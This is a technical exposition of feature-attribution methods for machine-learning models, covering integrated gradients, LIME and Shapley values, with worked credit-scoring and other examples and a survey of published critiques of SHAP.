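A suppressor's score is arguably true to the model even if it misleads about the data. If a clerk enters an age that is ten years too high, the prediction changes by ten times the weight on age, and a developer looking for the fault needs to know that weight. Haufe and colleagues answer that in their example nobody can change the noise by itself, because it also feeds into the first feature. Any feasible change to the noise changes both features and leaves the prediction unchanged. Changing only one of them produces inputs unlike any in the data.

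Each side is right about a different change. The weight gives the correct answer for the typing error but not for a patient who actually grows older. Neither the weight nor the contribution supports the conclusion that age is related to the disease, though a doctor who sees a large score next to "age" will probably draw it.

### Split gain and permutation importance

Many models have no coefficients, but their software still reports one global number per feature, often called a weight. *Variable's Importance* divides such measures into model-specific ones, which use the model's internal structure, and model-agnostic ones, which work for any model. Normalised regression coefficients are model-specific, and so is split gain, the usual measure for tree ensembles, which combine the predictions of many decision trees. *Variable Importance Plots* calls this kind of built-in measure natural for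 such models.

A decision tree sorts cases into groups with yes/no questions and gives every case in a group the same prediction, typically the group's average. Each question, or split, reduces the squared error on the training data. A feature's split gain is the total reduction from all the splits that use it.

Suppose two applicants with incomes of 40 have scores of 320 with no missed payments and 280 with one, while two with incomes of 60 have scores of 380 and 340 respectively. The average score is 330, and the squared distances from it add up to 5,200. Splitting by income gives two groups with averages of 300 and 360. The squared distances from those group averages add up to 1,600, so the gain for income is 3,600. Splitting each group by missed payments removes the remaining 1,600.

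Each of these gains is the sum of a feature's squared contributions. Measured from the average of the four scores, income contributes +30 or −30 to each score and the payment record contributes +20 or −20, so the gains are 4 × 30² = 3,600 and 4 × 20² = 1,600. Squaring removes the signs, so we can't tell from a gain of 3,600 whether higher income raises or lowers the score. The match also depends on the two features being uncorrelated. If they are correlated, the feature that the tree splits on first takes most of the shared part, as in the comparison of orders above. Some case-based systems reuse split gains as similarity weights.

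To compute permutation importance, we need only the model's predictions and the true outcomes. We shuffle one feature's values among the cases, so that each applicant gets someone else's income, and measure how much the prediction error rises. Grömping describes doing this in a random forest, where each tree is trained on a random selection of the cases, using the cases left out of that tree's training. She reports that the results resemble the plain average over orders for standard forests, and Feldman's weighted average for forests that use significance tests to select splits.

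In a linear model whose errors are unrelated to its features, shuffling a feature raises the mean squared error by 2 × (weight × standard deviation)². For the credit score, the increase is 7,200 for income and 3,200 for missed payments, the same ranking as standardised coefficients give. The correlation between the features does not affect these numbers because shuffling destroys it, though shuffling also creates unlikely applicants. In the suppressor example, shuffling the first feature raises the error from 0 to 20, and shuffling the pure noise feature raises it to 18. As Haufe and colleagues point out, a test that removes or alters features and measures the drop in performance will therefore make a method that assigns importance to suppressors look correct.

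Permutation importance also differs from a weight because it depends on whether the feature helps the model predict. Suppose a model has learned a chance pattern in its training data and adds 2 points to the score for every unit of the applicant's house number. The weight is 2, and house numbers contribute to nearly everyone's score. But house numbers don't predict who will repay, so shuffling them among new applicants barely changes the average error, and their permutation importance is about zero. In a tree that had learned the same pattern, house numbers would have a positive split gain, because split gain measures the reduction in error on the training data.

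## Slopes as local weights in non-linear models

Split gain and permutation importance give each feature one number for a whole population. To explain one prediction of a model without fixed weights, we can instead use each feature's slope at that input. The slope, or partial derivative, is the change in output per unit of the feature, for a very small change, while the other features stay fixed. It equals the weight in a linear model but varies from input to input in other models. On the bent income curve described earlier, the slope is 3 points per thousand for someone who earns 30 thousand and 1 point per thousand for someone who earns 50 thousand.

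A feature's slope can also depend on the other features. Suppose a model predicts the value of a square plot of land as a²b, where a is the length of a side and b is the price per unit of area. The slope for a is 2ab and the slope for b is a². When a and b are both 1, a has the larger slope (2 versus 1), but if a increases to 3 while b stays at 1, b has the larger slope (9 versus 6).

### Two questions and their names

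The slope measures the effect of a small change in a feature, while a contribution measures how much the feature's actual value added to the output. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) call the first kind of score a "local" attribution and the second a "global" attribution in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*.

They illustrate the difference with a linear model that predicts someone's capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another. A person deciding where to put her next dollar should compare the slopes, 1.05 and 10, and choose the second investment. But suppose she has already put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, and wants to know where her final $115,000 came from. The first contributed $105,000 and the second $10,000, so the ranking is reversed.

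Both of these attributions concern a single case, so "global" here has the less common sense noted earlier. *A Survey on Neural Network Interpretability* (2020) adds to the confusion by using "(global) attribution" for the coefficients of a linear model, which Ancona and colleagues would call local. Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, propose "sensitivity" for what slopes measure and "saliency" for the effect of each input on the prediction. These terms are clearer, but many researchers, including Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, already use "saliency" for the slope. A textbook chapter, *Saliency Maps*, lists "sensitivity map" and "feature contribution" as names for the same family of methods.

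### Where slopes fail as contributions

Suppose a model has one feature, x, and its output equals x up to 1 and stays at 1 for any higher x. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) compares an input of x = 2 with a reference of x = 0 in this model. The output is 0 at the reference and 1 at the input, and x must have produced the whole increase because it is the only feature, yet the slope at x = 2 is 0.

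A slope of zero correctly describes the effect of a small change, but not how much x contributed. This problem, known as saturation, matters in practice because a neural network's output often flattens out at high confidence. Sundararajan and colleagues show an image of a fireboat for which the slopes highlight irrelevant features.

A common adjustment is to multiply each slope by the feature's value, just as a linear model multiplies each weight by a value. This method is called gradient × input, where the gradient is the list of all the slopes at one input. It doesn't help with saturation, since a value of 2 times a slope of 0 is still 0. The scores can also add up to more than the change in the model's output. For the plot of land at a = 1 and b = 1, with a reference of a = 0 and b = 0, the scores are 2 × 1 = 2 and 1 × 1 = 1. They sum to 3, but the value of the plot rose only from 0 to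 1.

The total is too large because the slopes are steeper at the input than anywhere on the way there. Using the slopes at the reference would be no better, since both are 0 and the total would be 0. Gradient × input does give the right total for some models, such as networks that add no constants and whose only non-linear units are ReLUs, which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. Doubling every input to such a network doubles its output, whereas doubling both inputs to a²b multiplies the output by eight.

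### Averaging the slope along a line

We can correct the total by taking slopes all the way from the reference to the input. Move every feature at a steady pace, so that after a fraction t of the journey each one has covered a fraction t of its own distance:

position of feature i = rᵢ + t × (xᵢ − rᵢ)

Over a short step dt, feature i changes by (xᵢ − rᵢ) × dt. The output changes by that amount times the feature's current slope, summed over all the features. Now add up the steps from t = 0 to t = 1. The changes in output add up to the prediction minus the reference prediction. Each feature's terms add up to its total change times its average slope along the way, so

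contribution of feature i = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × average slope of feature i along the line

This is integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced. It replaces the fixed weight in the earlier linear formula with an average local weight. The contributions sum to the full gap as long as the output has no jumps.

For the plot of land, a and b both equal t along the line, so the slopes are 2t² and t²:

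| Fraction of the way (t) | Slope for a | Slope for b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.0625 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.75 | 1.125 | 0.5625 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Average over the whole line | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Each feature changed by 1, so the contributions are 2/3 and 1/3, which sum to 1. In the saturation example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average slope is 1/2. The contribution of x is therefore 1/2 × 2 = 1, which is the whole output.

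Software approximates the average with a limited number of slopes, between 20 and 300 according to Sundararajan and colleagues. With 20 evenly spaced points ending at the input, the plot's contributions are 0.72 and 0.36. They sum to 1.08 instead of 1, a sign that we need more points.

Dividing a contribution by the change in the feature still gives a weight, but this is the average weight along the path from the reference to the input. For the side of the plot, the average weight is 2/3, while the slope at the input is 2. So we can't work out the contribution from the slope at the input, the feature's value and its reference value alone. We also need to know how the model behaves in between.

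### The path and the reference

The straight line is one of many possible routes. Suppose we first lengthen the side from 0 to 1 while land is free, then raise the price. The first step adds no value and the second adds all of it, so price gets a contribution of 1 and the side gets 0. If we raise the price first, the contributions are reversed. Shapley values average the two orders and give 1/2 to each. All of these splits sum to 1, so we can't use the sum to choose a route.

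Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line as the simplest path and the only single path that always treats interchangeable features alike. They also argue that methods that add up slopes along a path are the only ones that satisfy a short list of reasonable requirements. Other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, give four sets of requirements that do single out integrated gradients within a specified class of methods. Other choices can still be reasonable, and Sarpong and Commey list alternatives such as paths that adapt to the model and paths that pass through versions of an image at different scales.

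Even the straight line depends on how we record the data, although changing the units makes no difference, for the same reason as in a linear model. Suppose the model receives the plot's area instead of its side length. The value is now area × price, so the two features have symmetrical roles and each contributes 1/2. The predictions are the same, but price's contribution has risen from 1/3 to 1/2 because length does not increase steadily when area does.

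The reference has a larger effect here than in a linear model. The next table shows the integrated gradients for the same plot, with a = 1 and b = 1, against four references.

| Reference side | Reference price | Reference value of plot | Side contributes | Price contributes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 1.08 | −0.58 |

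The reference side is 0 in both of the first two rows, but the side's contribution rises from 0.67 to 1 because the reference price changes. This can't happen in a linear model, where changing one feature's reference value doesn't affect another feature's contribution.

Higgs and colleagues describe an example from Mamalakis and colleagues, who trained a network to estimate the average global temperature from a map of one year's temperatures. The contributions for 2022 came from broad areas of the tropics and subtropics when the reference was 0°C everywhere, and from land and mid-latitude oceans when it was the average for 1850–1880. They were small everywhere when the reference was 2025, which was 0.3°C warmer. A reader who saw only one of these contribution maps could easily mistake it for the explanation of why 2022 was warm.

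Whatever path or reference we choose, additive scores cannot always match the effects of removing features both separately and together. Setting the plot's side to zero lowers its value by 1, and so does setting the price to zero, but setting both to zero still lowers it by only 1. No pair of scores can match all three results, because two scores of 1 sum to 2. Ancona and colleagues prove that none of the five methods they examine, including gradient × input and integrated gradients, can match the effect of removing each possible group of features unless the model behaves linearly. In that case, all five give identical scores. A shallow network they tested, which classified the sentiment of texts, came close to this case because each word's effect hardly depended on the others.

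### Slopes and contributions in trained networks

The choice between slopes and contributions would matter less if the two were usually similar. Higgs and colleagues tested this on a network that forecasts the Lorenz-63 system, a set of three equations that weather researchers use as a simple case of chaos. The system's state has three variables, x, y and z, and traces a butterfly shape with two lobes. Because the equations are known, the researchers could also calculate the true slopes, and contributions based on them, without using the network.

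Between the lobes, x and y are near zero and a tiny change in either can determine which lobe the system enters next. The slopes for x and y are therefore highest there. Their gradient × input scores are close to zero there, because the method multiplies those slopes by values near zero. Across 500 sampled states, the correlation between slopes and scores of the gradient × input type was between −0.08 and 0.02. Ignoring the signs raised it to at most 0.35. Integrated gradients and Shapley values, both computed with the average state as baseline, formed a third group.

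Each group agreed well with its own version calculated from the equations, so the correlations are low because the groups measure different things, not because one of the methods was faulty. The system has only three variables, though, so the exact correlations probably won't carry over to a full weather model.

The same experiment is a reason for caution about slopes in general, because the network's slopes were furthest from the true ones inside the lobes, where its forecasts were most accurate. Errors grow slowly there, so a network can have the wrong slopes and still forecast well.

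In larger weather models, slopes are useful when someone wants to know the effect of a change. Higgs and colleagues report that Vonich and Hakim used the slopes of GraphCast, a neural network that forecasts the weather, to find better starting conditions for its forecasts, and cut ten-day errors by 86%. But when Tian and colleagues compared GraphCast's slopes with those of a conventional weather model, they found that GraphCast overestimated the effect of moisture by a factor of about ten.

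In a language model, each word enters the network as a list of numbers and has a slope for every number, so the slopes must be combined to give one score per word. Bastings and Filippova explain two ways to do this. The first takes the overall size of the slopes, which measures how sensitive the output is to the word and has no sign. The second, gradient × input, multiplies each slope by the corresponding number and adds up the products, so the score can be positive or negative. Integrated gradients also needs a reference text, such as all zeros or a row of placeholders for missing words.

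Many language models also compute attention weights, which set how much the network draws on each position in the text at one stage of its calculation. Researchers have often treated these weights as the importance of each word. Bastings and Filippova object that by that stage a position may already contain information from other words, and that the weight leaves out everything the network does before and after. In experiments they review, mostly on small text classifiers, researchers could often find completely different attention weights that led to the same prediction. Attention weights therefore shouldn't be read as slopes of the output or as contributions to it.

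### LIME

Integrated gradients needs access to the model's slopes. LIME needs only its predictions. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, describe the method for texts and images roughly as follows:

1. Describe the input with on/off features that a person can understand, such as whether a word is present or whether a patch of the image is visible.
2. Create many altered inputs by switching off features at random.
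3. Get the model's prediction for each altered input.
4. Give more weight to the altered inputs that are closer to the original.
5. Fit a linear model to these predictions, using a limited number of features, and report its coefficients.

LIME's scores are therefore the weights of the substitute model from the last step. The weight of an on/off feature is also its contribution within that model. Whether it is a contribution within the original model depends on how well the substitute fits.

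If the original model is linear, the match is exact. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, prove that, with enough altered images, a patch's coefficient is the sum over its pixels of weight × (value − replacement value). The replacement values, which LIME shows when a patch is switched off, serve as the reference. By default, LIME replaces a patch with its own average colour, so a patch of nearly uniform colour hardly changes when switched off and can score close to zero even if the network depends on it.

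The match no longer holds when features interact. For the plot of land, let "on" mean 1 and "off" mean 0, so the value is 1 when both features are on and 0 in the other three cases. If all four cases count equally, the best linear fit has coefficients of 1/2 and 1/2, which happen to sum to the correct total of 1. If we instead give no weight to the case with both features off because it is too far away, the coefficients become 1 and 1, which sum to 2. For a linear model, the coefficients would be the same however quickly the weights fell off with distance.

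Garreau and Mardaoui study a similar case in images, a simple detector that outputs 1 only if every pixel of a certain shape is bright. When images far from the original count almost as much as near ones, each patch containing part of the shape gets a coefficient of about 1 if the shape lies in one patch, 1/2 if it covers two and 1/4 if it covers three, halving with each further patch. With three patches the coefficients sum to about 3/4, although hiding all three lowers the output by 1. The coefficients still rank the patches sensibly, since only those patches matter, but they are no longer additive contributions. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if a model is highly non-linear even close to the input, and suggest measuring how well the linear substitute fits.

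For tables of numbers, LIME by default divides each feature's range into four bins with equal numbers of cases, and counts a feature as "on" when an altered case falls into the same bin as the original. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) shows that for a linear model, each feature's score is proportional to its weight. The paper's formulas imply that the score is the weight times the difference between the feature's average value in the applicant's own bin and its average over the other three bins.

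Suppose the four income bins have averages of 20, 34, 46 and 60 thousand, with boundaries at 27, 40 and 52. Our first applicant earns 50, so LIME gives her income a score of 3 × (46 − 38) = 24, which differs from both the weight of 3 and the contribution of 30. Someone who earns 41 also gets 24, while someone who earns 39 gets −24. If the first applicant's income rose to 53, her score would jump from 24 to 80, although her contribution relative to the average applicant would rise only from 30 to 39. Users who see the score without the bins would have trouble understanding the jump.

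Garreau and von Luxburg note in *Explaining the Explainer* (2020) that LIME's scores come close to those of gradient-based methods when features aren't divided into bins, and that binning loses "the obvious link with the gradient". If we sampled plots of land very near a = 1 and b = 1 and fitted a linear model to their values, its coefficients would be close to the slopes, 2 and 1. So LIME can produce something like a slope or something like a contribution, depending on how we set up its features.

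For images, Garreau and Mardaoui compared LIME with integrated gradients summed over each patch. They listed the five highest-scoring patches from each method and divided the number on both lists by the number on at least one. This ratio averaged 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer and 0.71 for one with twelve layers. For InceptionV3, a much larger image classifier, it was 0.35, which corresponds to sharing two or three patches out of five. Random choice would give about 0.05. The scores differed considerably even where the lists were similar, so the agreement is about which patches matter, not how much each contributed.

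The link disappears for decision trees. A tree's output changes only in jumps, so its slope is zero except at the jumps, where it is undefined. In the small tree from the previous section, the split on income separates groups with average scores of 300 and 360. But the slope for income is zero for all four applicants, so integrated gradients, which averages slopes, also gives income no credit. LIME gives income a score because it compares predictions on both sides of the jump, although Garreau and von Luxburg found that LIME's scores for tree-based models can contain misleading artefacts.

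## Shapley values: contributions without weights

A decision tree has no useful slopes, but its prediction still depends on which of an applicant's features we know. Shapley values use only this dependence, so they work for any model that returns a number. Lloyd Shapley proposed them in 1953 to divide a group's earnings among its members. In 2017, Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published SHAP, which applies them to features. The contributions in the small tree from earlier, 30 points up or down for income and 20 for the payment record, are the Shapley values.

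### Averaging over every order

To compute Shapley values, we first need a value function, v(S), which gives the model's output when only the features in the set S are present. For now, an absent feature takes its reference value. The features then join one at a time, and each gets credit for the change in output when it joins. Since this change can depend on which features joined earlier, we average it over all possible orders. With n features, the result is

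Shapley value of feature i = sum over all sets S without i of [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

Here |S| is the number of features in S, and the fraction with the factorials is the share of orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i.

For the plot of land worth a²b, with a = 1 and b = 1 and a reference of 0 for both, there are four sets to consider:

| Features present | Side (a) | Price (b) | Value of plot |
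|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Side | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Price | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The side adds 0 if it joins first and 1 if it joins second. Each happens in half of the orderings, so its Shapley value is 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1 = 1/2. The same calculation gives 1/2 for price.

Integrated gradients split the same total into 2/3 and 1/3, because they use the slopes between the reference and the input, and squaring the side increases its share. The Shapley value uses only the four cases in the table, so it would give 1/2 and 1/2 for a¹⁰⁰b too. It would also stay at 1/2 and 1/2 if the model received the plot's area instead of the length of its side, a change that shifted the split for integrated gradients.

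The Shapley value depends on what we count as one feature. If the model receives the plot's length and width separately instead of its area, the plot's value is length × width × price, and each of the three features gets 1/3. Price's share falls from 1/2 to 1/3, although the plot, its value and the reference are the same.

### The four axioms

Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies four conditions, or axioms:

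1. Efficiency: the shares sum to the total, which here is the prediction minus the reference prediction.
2. Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set get the same share.
3. Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
4. Additivity: if a model's output is the sum of two trees' outputs, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in the two trees.

In the proof, we write any value function as a sum of bonuses, one for each group of features. A group's bonus enters the total only once all its members are present. By the dummy axiom, features outside the group get none of its bonus. By symmetry the members get equal shares, and by efficiency those shares add up to the bonus. By additivity, a feature's Shapley value is the sum of its shares over all the groups. The Shapley value therefore divides every interaction equally among the features that take part in it.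 In the plot of land example, the only bonus is the 1 that side and price produce together.

Two models can use the same features differently and still give them the same Shapley values. For example, one lender might approve only applicants who have both a steady job and savings, while another approves anyone who has either. Approval counts as 1 and refusal as 0, and an applicant who has both is compared with a reference applicant who has neither. Her job and her savings each get a value of 1/2 at both lenders. But if she lost her job, the first lender would refuse her and the second would still approve her.

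*How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) measures this difference directly, using two effects for each feature. The standalone effect is the change from giving the reference case the feature's actual value, and the in-context effect is the change from taking that value away from the actual case. With two features and one reference case, the Shapley value is the average of the two effects. For the applicant's job, the standalone effect is 0 at the first lender and 1 at the second, while the in-context effect is 1 at the first and 0 at the second.

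Oh uses these effects to label features. For example, a feature is "amplified" when the other features strengthen its effect and "redundant" when they can substitute for it. In tests on eight real datasets with six kinds of model, 45–57% of feature pairs with nearly identical SHAP values got different labels, depending on the user's threshold for the smallest effect worth counting. In a model of medical insurance costs, smoking had a large standalone effect and an interaction effect that changed sign at a body-mass index of 30. A single SHAP value for smoking would combine the two.

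### Interacting causes

Biologists had a similar problem separating the contributions of genes and environment. In *The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes* (1974), the geneticist Richard Lewontin imagines two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can measure their contributions by counting each man's bricks. If one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it would be absurd to compare their contributions by the volumes of mortar and brick. Lewontin argues that when causes interact, there is no unique way to divide the effect among them.

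In *Apportioning Causal Responsibility* (1988), the philosopher Elliott Sober considered whether an effect can be divided among its causes. The answer depends on how the causes combine, and no calculation can supply shares that the process lacks. For example, the gravitational force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses, so it makes no sense to ask how much of the force comes from each. We can still say that there would be no force if either mass were absent.

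The value of the plot is also a product, so splitting the credit 1/2 and 1/2 or 2/3 and 1/3 is a matter of convention. We need a convention only because both features differ from the reference. If only the side differs, it accounts for the whole difference in value, and both methods give it all the credit.

The case for the Shapley axioms is that people often have to divide a joint result. Two business partners, for example, have to split their profit even if neither could have earned any of it alone. They need a rule that both would accept before knowing whom it will favour, and it is hard to object to equal shares for equal additions or to shares that add up to the whole profit. Someone who has to show an applicant one number per feature, with the numbers adding up to the correct total, is in a similar position.

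However, fair division is meant for people with competing claims, and features such as income and missed payments have no claims. The applicant wants to learn about the model, and a fair split may not tell her what would happen if she changed anything. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) argues that the game-theoretic set-up doesn't match the uses people propose for the results, and advises against Shapley-value-based explanations except in narrow settings where they have a clear interpretation.

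### The exact link to weights

Linear models are such a setting. As we saw, a feature's Shapley value in a linear model is weight × (value − mean) when the features are independent. Independence is unnecessary if we replace each absent feature with values drawn from the population, without regard to the features we know, and average the predictions. The value function is then

v(S) = b + sum of weight × value for features in S + sum of weight × mean for all other features

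When a feature joins, its weight × mean turns into weight × value and nothing else changes, however strongly the features are correlated.

In *Regional Explanations*, Amoukou and Brunel (2026) prove a more general formula for models that use a different linear rule in each region of the data. With one region, the formula reduces to weight × (value − mean). With several, a feature can get credit from a rule that doesn't apply to the case being explained.

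To adapt their example, suppose a lender scores private applicants on income and business applicants on turnover, with a weight of 2 points per thousand of turnover. Half of the applicants are businesses, and the features are independent. One private applicant has a sideline with a recorded turnover 20 thousand above average. In half of the orders in which the features can be added, turnover comes before applicant type. There is then a 50% chance that turnover counts, so adding it raises the expected score by 0.5 × 2 × 20 = 20 points. In the other half, we already know she is a private applicant, so adding turnover doesn't change the expected score. Turnover's Shapley value is therefore 10 points, although the rule for private applicants doesn't include turnover.

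Amoukou and Brunel regard this as a failure to find the locally important features, and show that LIME has the same problem. The 10 points are correct in a comparison with a population that is half businesses, and the feature that records the type of applicant gets 10 points less to compensate. But she could double her turnover without changing her score, which few people who saw "+10" next to turnover would expect.

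### What it means for a feature to be absent

A model usually needs a value for every feature, so we must choose a replacement for any that is absent. This choice determines the value function, which Sarpong and Commey say is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution. The single-reference version inserts a fixed value, as with the plot of land. The marginal version draws the absent features from the population independently of the known ones, as in the linear derivation above. The conditional version draws them from people who share the applicant's known feature values. The marginal and conditional versions agree only when the features are independent.

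To see how much this matters, suppose a lender uses only income:

score = 200 + 3 × income in thousands + 0 × rent

The average applicant earns 40 thousand and scores 320. Our applicant earns 50 thousand, scores 350, and pays 200 a month more rent than average. Among the lender's applicants, each extra 100 of monthly rent is associated with 4 thousand more income, so those who pay the same rent as she does earn 48 thousand on average.

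| Features known | Output, rent and income drawn independently | Output, unknown features drawn given the known ones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 320 | 320 |
| Income | 350 | 350 |
| Rent | 320 | 344 |
| Both | 350 | 350 |
| Contribution of income | 30 | 18 |
| Contribution of rent | 0 | 12 |

In the last column, rent adds 24 points if it is included first, because her income is probably high given her rent, and nothing if it is included after income. Its contribution is the average of the two, 12. If her rent were 200 below average instead, it would contribute −12 and income would contribute +42. Rent has a weight of zero in all of these cases.

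This doesn't violate the dummy axiom, because the axioms apply to the value function, not directly to the model. Knowing the rent changes what we expect the model's output to be, even though rent never changes the output itself. A method can therefore satisfy all four axioms and still credit a feature that the model doesn't use.

Oh points out that marginal replacement can create unrealistic combinations of correlated features, which force the model to extrapolate, while conditional replacement keeps the combinations realistic but measures something different. For the applicant, attributing 12 points to rent is misleading, since moving to a more expensive flat wouldn't raise her score. A regulator might prefer conditional replacement because it can reveal that scores differ with a characteristic that the lender leaves out of the formula but for which income is a proxy.

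The conditional version is also harder to compute because it requires estimating how the features depend on one another, and errors in that estimate affect the contributions. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional expectations, but the widely used versions that work for any model draw absent features independently of the present ones. A reader therefore can't tell from a SHAP value alone which version produced it.

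### From one prediction to a ranking

Developers often want one ranking of features for the whole model. The usual method, according to *φ-Table* (2025), is to average each feature's absolute SHAP values over a sample of cases. This ranking does not show whether a feature raises or lowers predictions, how uncertain its score is, or whether the order would hold in another sample.

Two other summaries apply the Shapley formula to a property of the whole population. Shapley effects, which Art Owen introduced in 2014, divide up the variance of the output. Their value function is the variance that a set of features explains, so for a linear model they equal the plain average over feature orders described in the discussion of correlated features. SAGE, which Ian Covert, Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2020, divides up the model's accuracy. Its value function is the reduction in prediction error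 from giving the model the features in a set.

The difference is clearest with a feature that the model uses but shouldn't. Suppose a model adds or subtracts 10 points for income and 10 for the applicant's house number, and all combinations of the two are equally common. Among new applicants, income predicts the true outcome exactly as it does in the model, but house number is unrelated to the outcome.

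| Summary | What it measures | Income | House number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP value | Size of the change in output | 10 | 10 |
| Shapley effect | Variance of the output | 100 | 100 |
| SAGE | Reduction in mean squared error | +100 | −100 |

The first two summaries rank the features equally because the model responds to them equally. SAGE gives house number a negative value because the predictions would be better without it. The permutation importance of house number would be zero, as in the earlier example.

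Even two summaries of a model's output, such as the mean absolute contribution and the variance, can rank features differently. Suppose one applicant in a hundred has been bankrupt, and bankruptcy lowers an applicant's score by 200 points. Measured from the average, bankruptcy contributes −198 to those applicants and +2 to everyone else, so its mean absolute contribution is about 4. A feature that adds or subtracts 5 points for everyone has a mean absolute contribution of 5, so it ranks higher by that measure. But bankruptcy's contributions have a variance of 396, compared with 25 for the other feature. A lender that dropped the feature with the lower mean absolute contribution would drop bankruptcy, even though it has a much larger effect on the applicants who have been bankrupt.

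Amoukou and Brunel favour the global measures partly because adding features never reduces the variance explained, so Shapley effects can't be negative. In a local Shapley value, a feature can raise the output in some orders and lower it in others, and the changes can cancel to zero. Their own method, R-LOCO, measures how much worse each case's prediction becomes without a given feature. It then groups cases with similar results and gives every case the average for its group. These scores avoid the cancellation, but they describe predictive accuracy, so they don't sum to the gap between a prediction and its reference. Lewontin objected to reading shares of variance as shares of causation, and his objection still applies to Shapley effects because averaging over orders doesn't remove it.

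### Irrelevant features with high scores

A research group around Joao Marques-Silva has argued since 2023 that the cancellation makes SHAP's theory unsound. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) compares Shapley values with a definition of relevance from logic. A set of features is sufficient if fixing their values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if we removed any feature from it, and otherwise it is irrelevant.

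Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, illustrate the problem with a model that has two yes/no features:

| First feature | Second feature | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the bottom row, the first feature guarantees an output of 1 by itself, so it is relevant and the second feature is irrelevant. If all four rows are equally likely, the average output is 0.75. It becomes 1 if we know only the first feature, 1.25 if we know only the second, and 1 if we know both. The first feature therefore raises the average by 0.25 when it is added first and lowers it by 0.25 when it is added second, so its Shapley value is 0. The second feature raises the average by 0.5 when it is added first and leaves it unchanged when it is added second, so its Shapley value is 0.25. By changing the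 outputs in the top two rows, we can make the irrelevant feature's Shapley value as large as we like while the relevant feature's stays at 0.

Comparing the case with a single reference doesn't help. If both features are 0 in the reference, the first gets 0.5 and the second gets 1.

*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant features can outrank relevant ones in yes/no functions with any number of variables. The conference talk *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Marques-Silva, 2026) reports how often this happens across all 65,536 such functions of four variables. In 61.7% of them, an irrelevant feature outscores a relevant one for at least one of the 16 possible inputs. The problem is less common for a single prediction, occurring in 105,184 of the 1,048,576 combinations of a function and an input, or about one in ten. An irrelevant feature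 has the highest score in 1.9% of the functions.

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) examined two published decision trees in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* to answer the objection that these functions are artificial. An irrelevant feature outscored a relevant one for 151 of 768 possible inputs (19.7%) in a tree for diagnosing meningitis, and for 82 of 486 (16.8%) in a tree for judging whether a fruit is ripe. In models they built from five public datasets, the rate ranged from 11.5% to 33.3%. These calculations treat all combinations of features as equally likely, but some combinations of symptoms are more common than others in real patients, so the rates in a clinic could be higher or lower.

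The meningitis tree diagnoses the disease in a patient who is over five years old, lives in a rural area, isn't vomiting and has no petechiae (tiny red spots under the skin). His age combined with either his rural home or the absence of vomiting guarantees this diagnosis, so petechiae are irrelevant. Yet petechiae have a Shapley value of −0.143, which is larger in magnitude than the 0.045 for each of home and vomiting.

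### Replies and repairs

The −0.143 has a sensible interpretation. In this tree, petechiae alone guarantee the diagnosis, so learning that a patient has none makes the diagnosis less likely until we know more. The tree still gives this patient the diagnosis. A doctor could reasonably want to know both facts, but the score would mislead her if she took it to mean that his diagnosis depends on petechiae.

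Huang and Marques-Silva discuss the objection that Shapley values and relevance measure different things. They reply that they can't see what meaning such scores could have that wouldn't mislead people. They also quote Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko, who wrote in 2010 that a feature with "no influence on the prediction" would get a contribution of zero. This is true if "no influence" means that the feature never changes the output for any input, as in the dummy axiom, but not if it means that the feature can't change this particular prediction while the sufficient features stay fixed. Many users would probably assume the second meaning, so the complaint about the wording is fair. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) also rejects interpretations that rely on the sign of a score, because an irrelevant feature plays no part in setting the prediction or changing it.

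But the group's requirement that a score be zero exactly when a feature is irrelevant would also rule out the contributions in a linear model. For example, the second applicant's payment record contributed zero because it matched the average applicant's, even though his score depends on it. Relevance is closer to a weight in that it concerns what the prediction depends on and needs no reference.

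Other defenders appeal to SHAP's record. Létoffé and colleagues quote a paper that acknowledges the criticism but points to SHAP's "demonstrated effectiveness" and to more than 34,000 citations of the original article by May 2025. They answer that popularity can't establish rigour, and they want researchers to reassess the main conclusions of the many publications that rely on SHAP. Citations are weak evidence because people can cite SHAP and still misinterpret its scores. But the counterexamples alone don't show that the published conclusions are wrong, since that depends on whether the researchers in each study needed to know what moved a prediction away from the average or what the prediction depended on.

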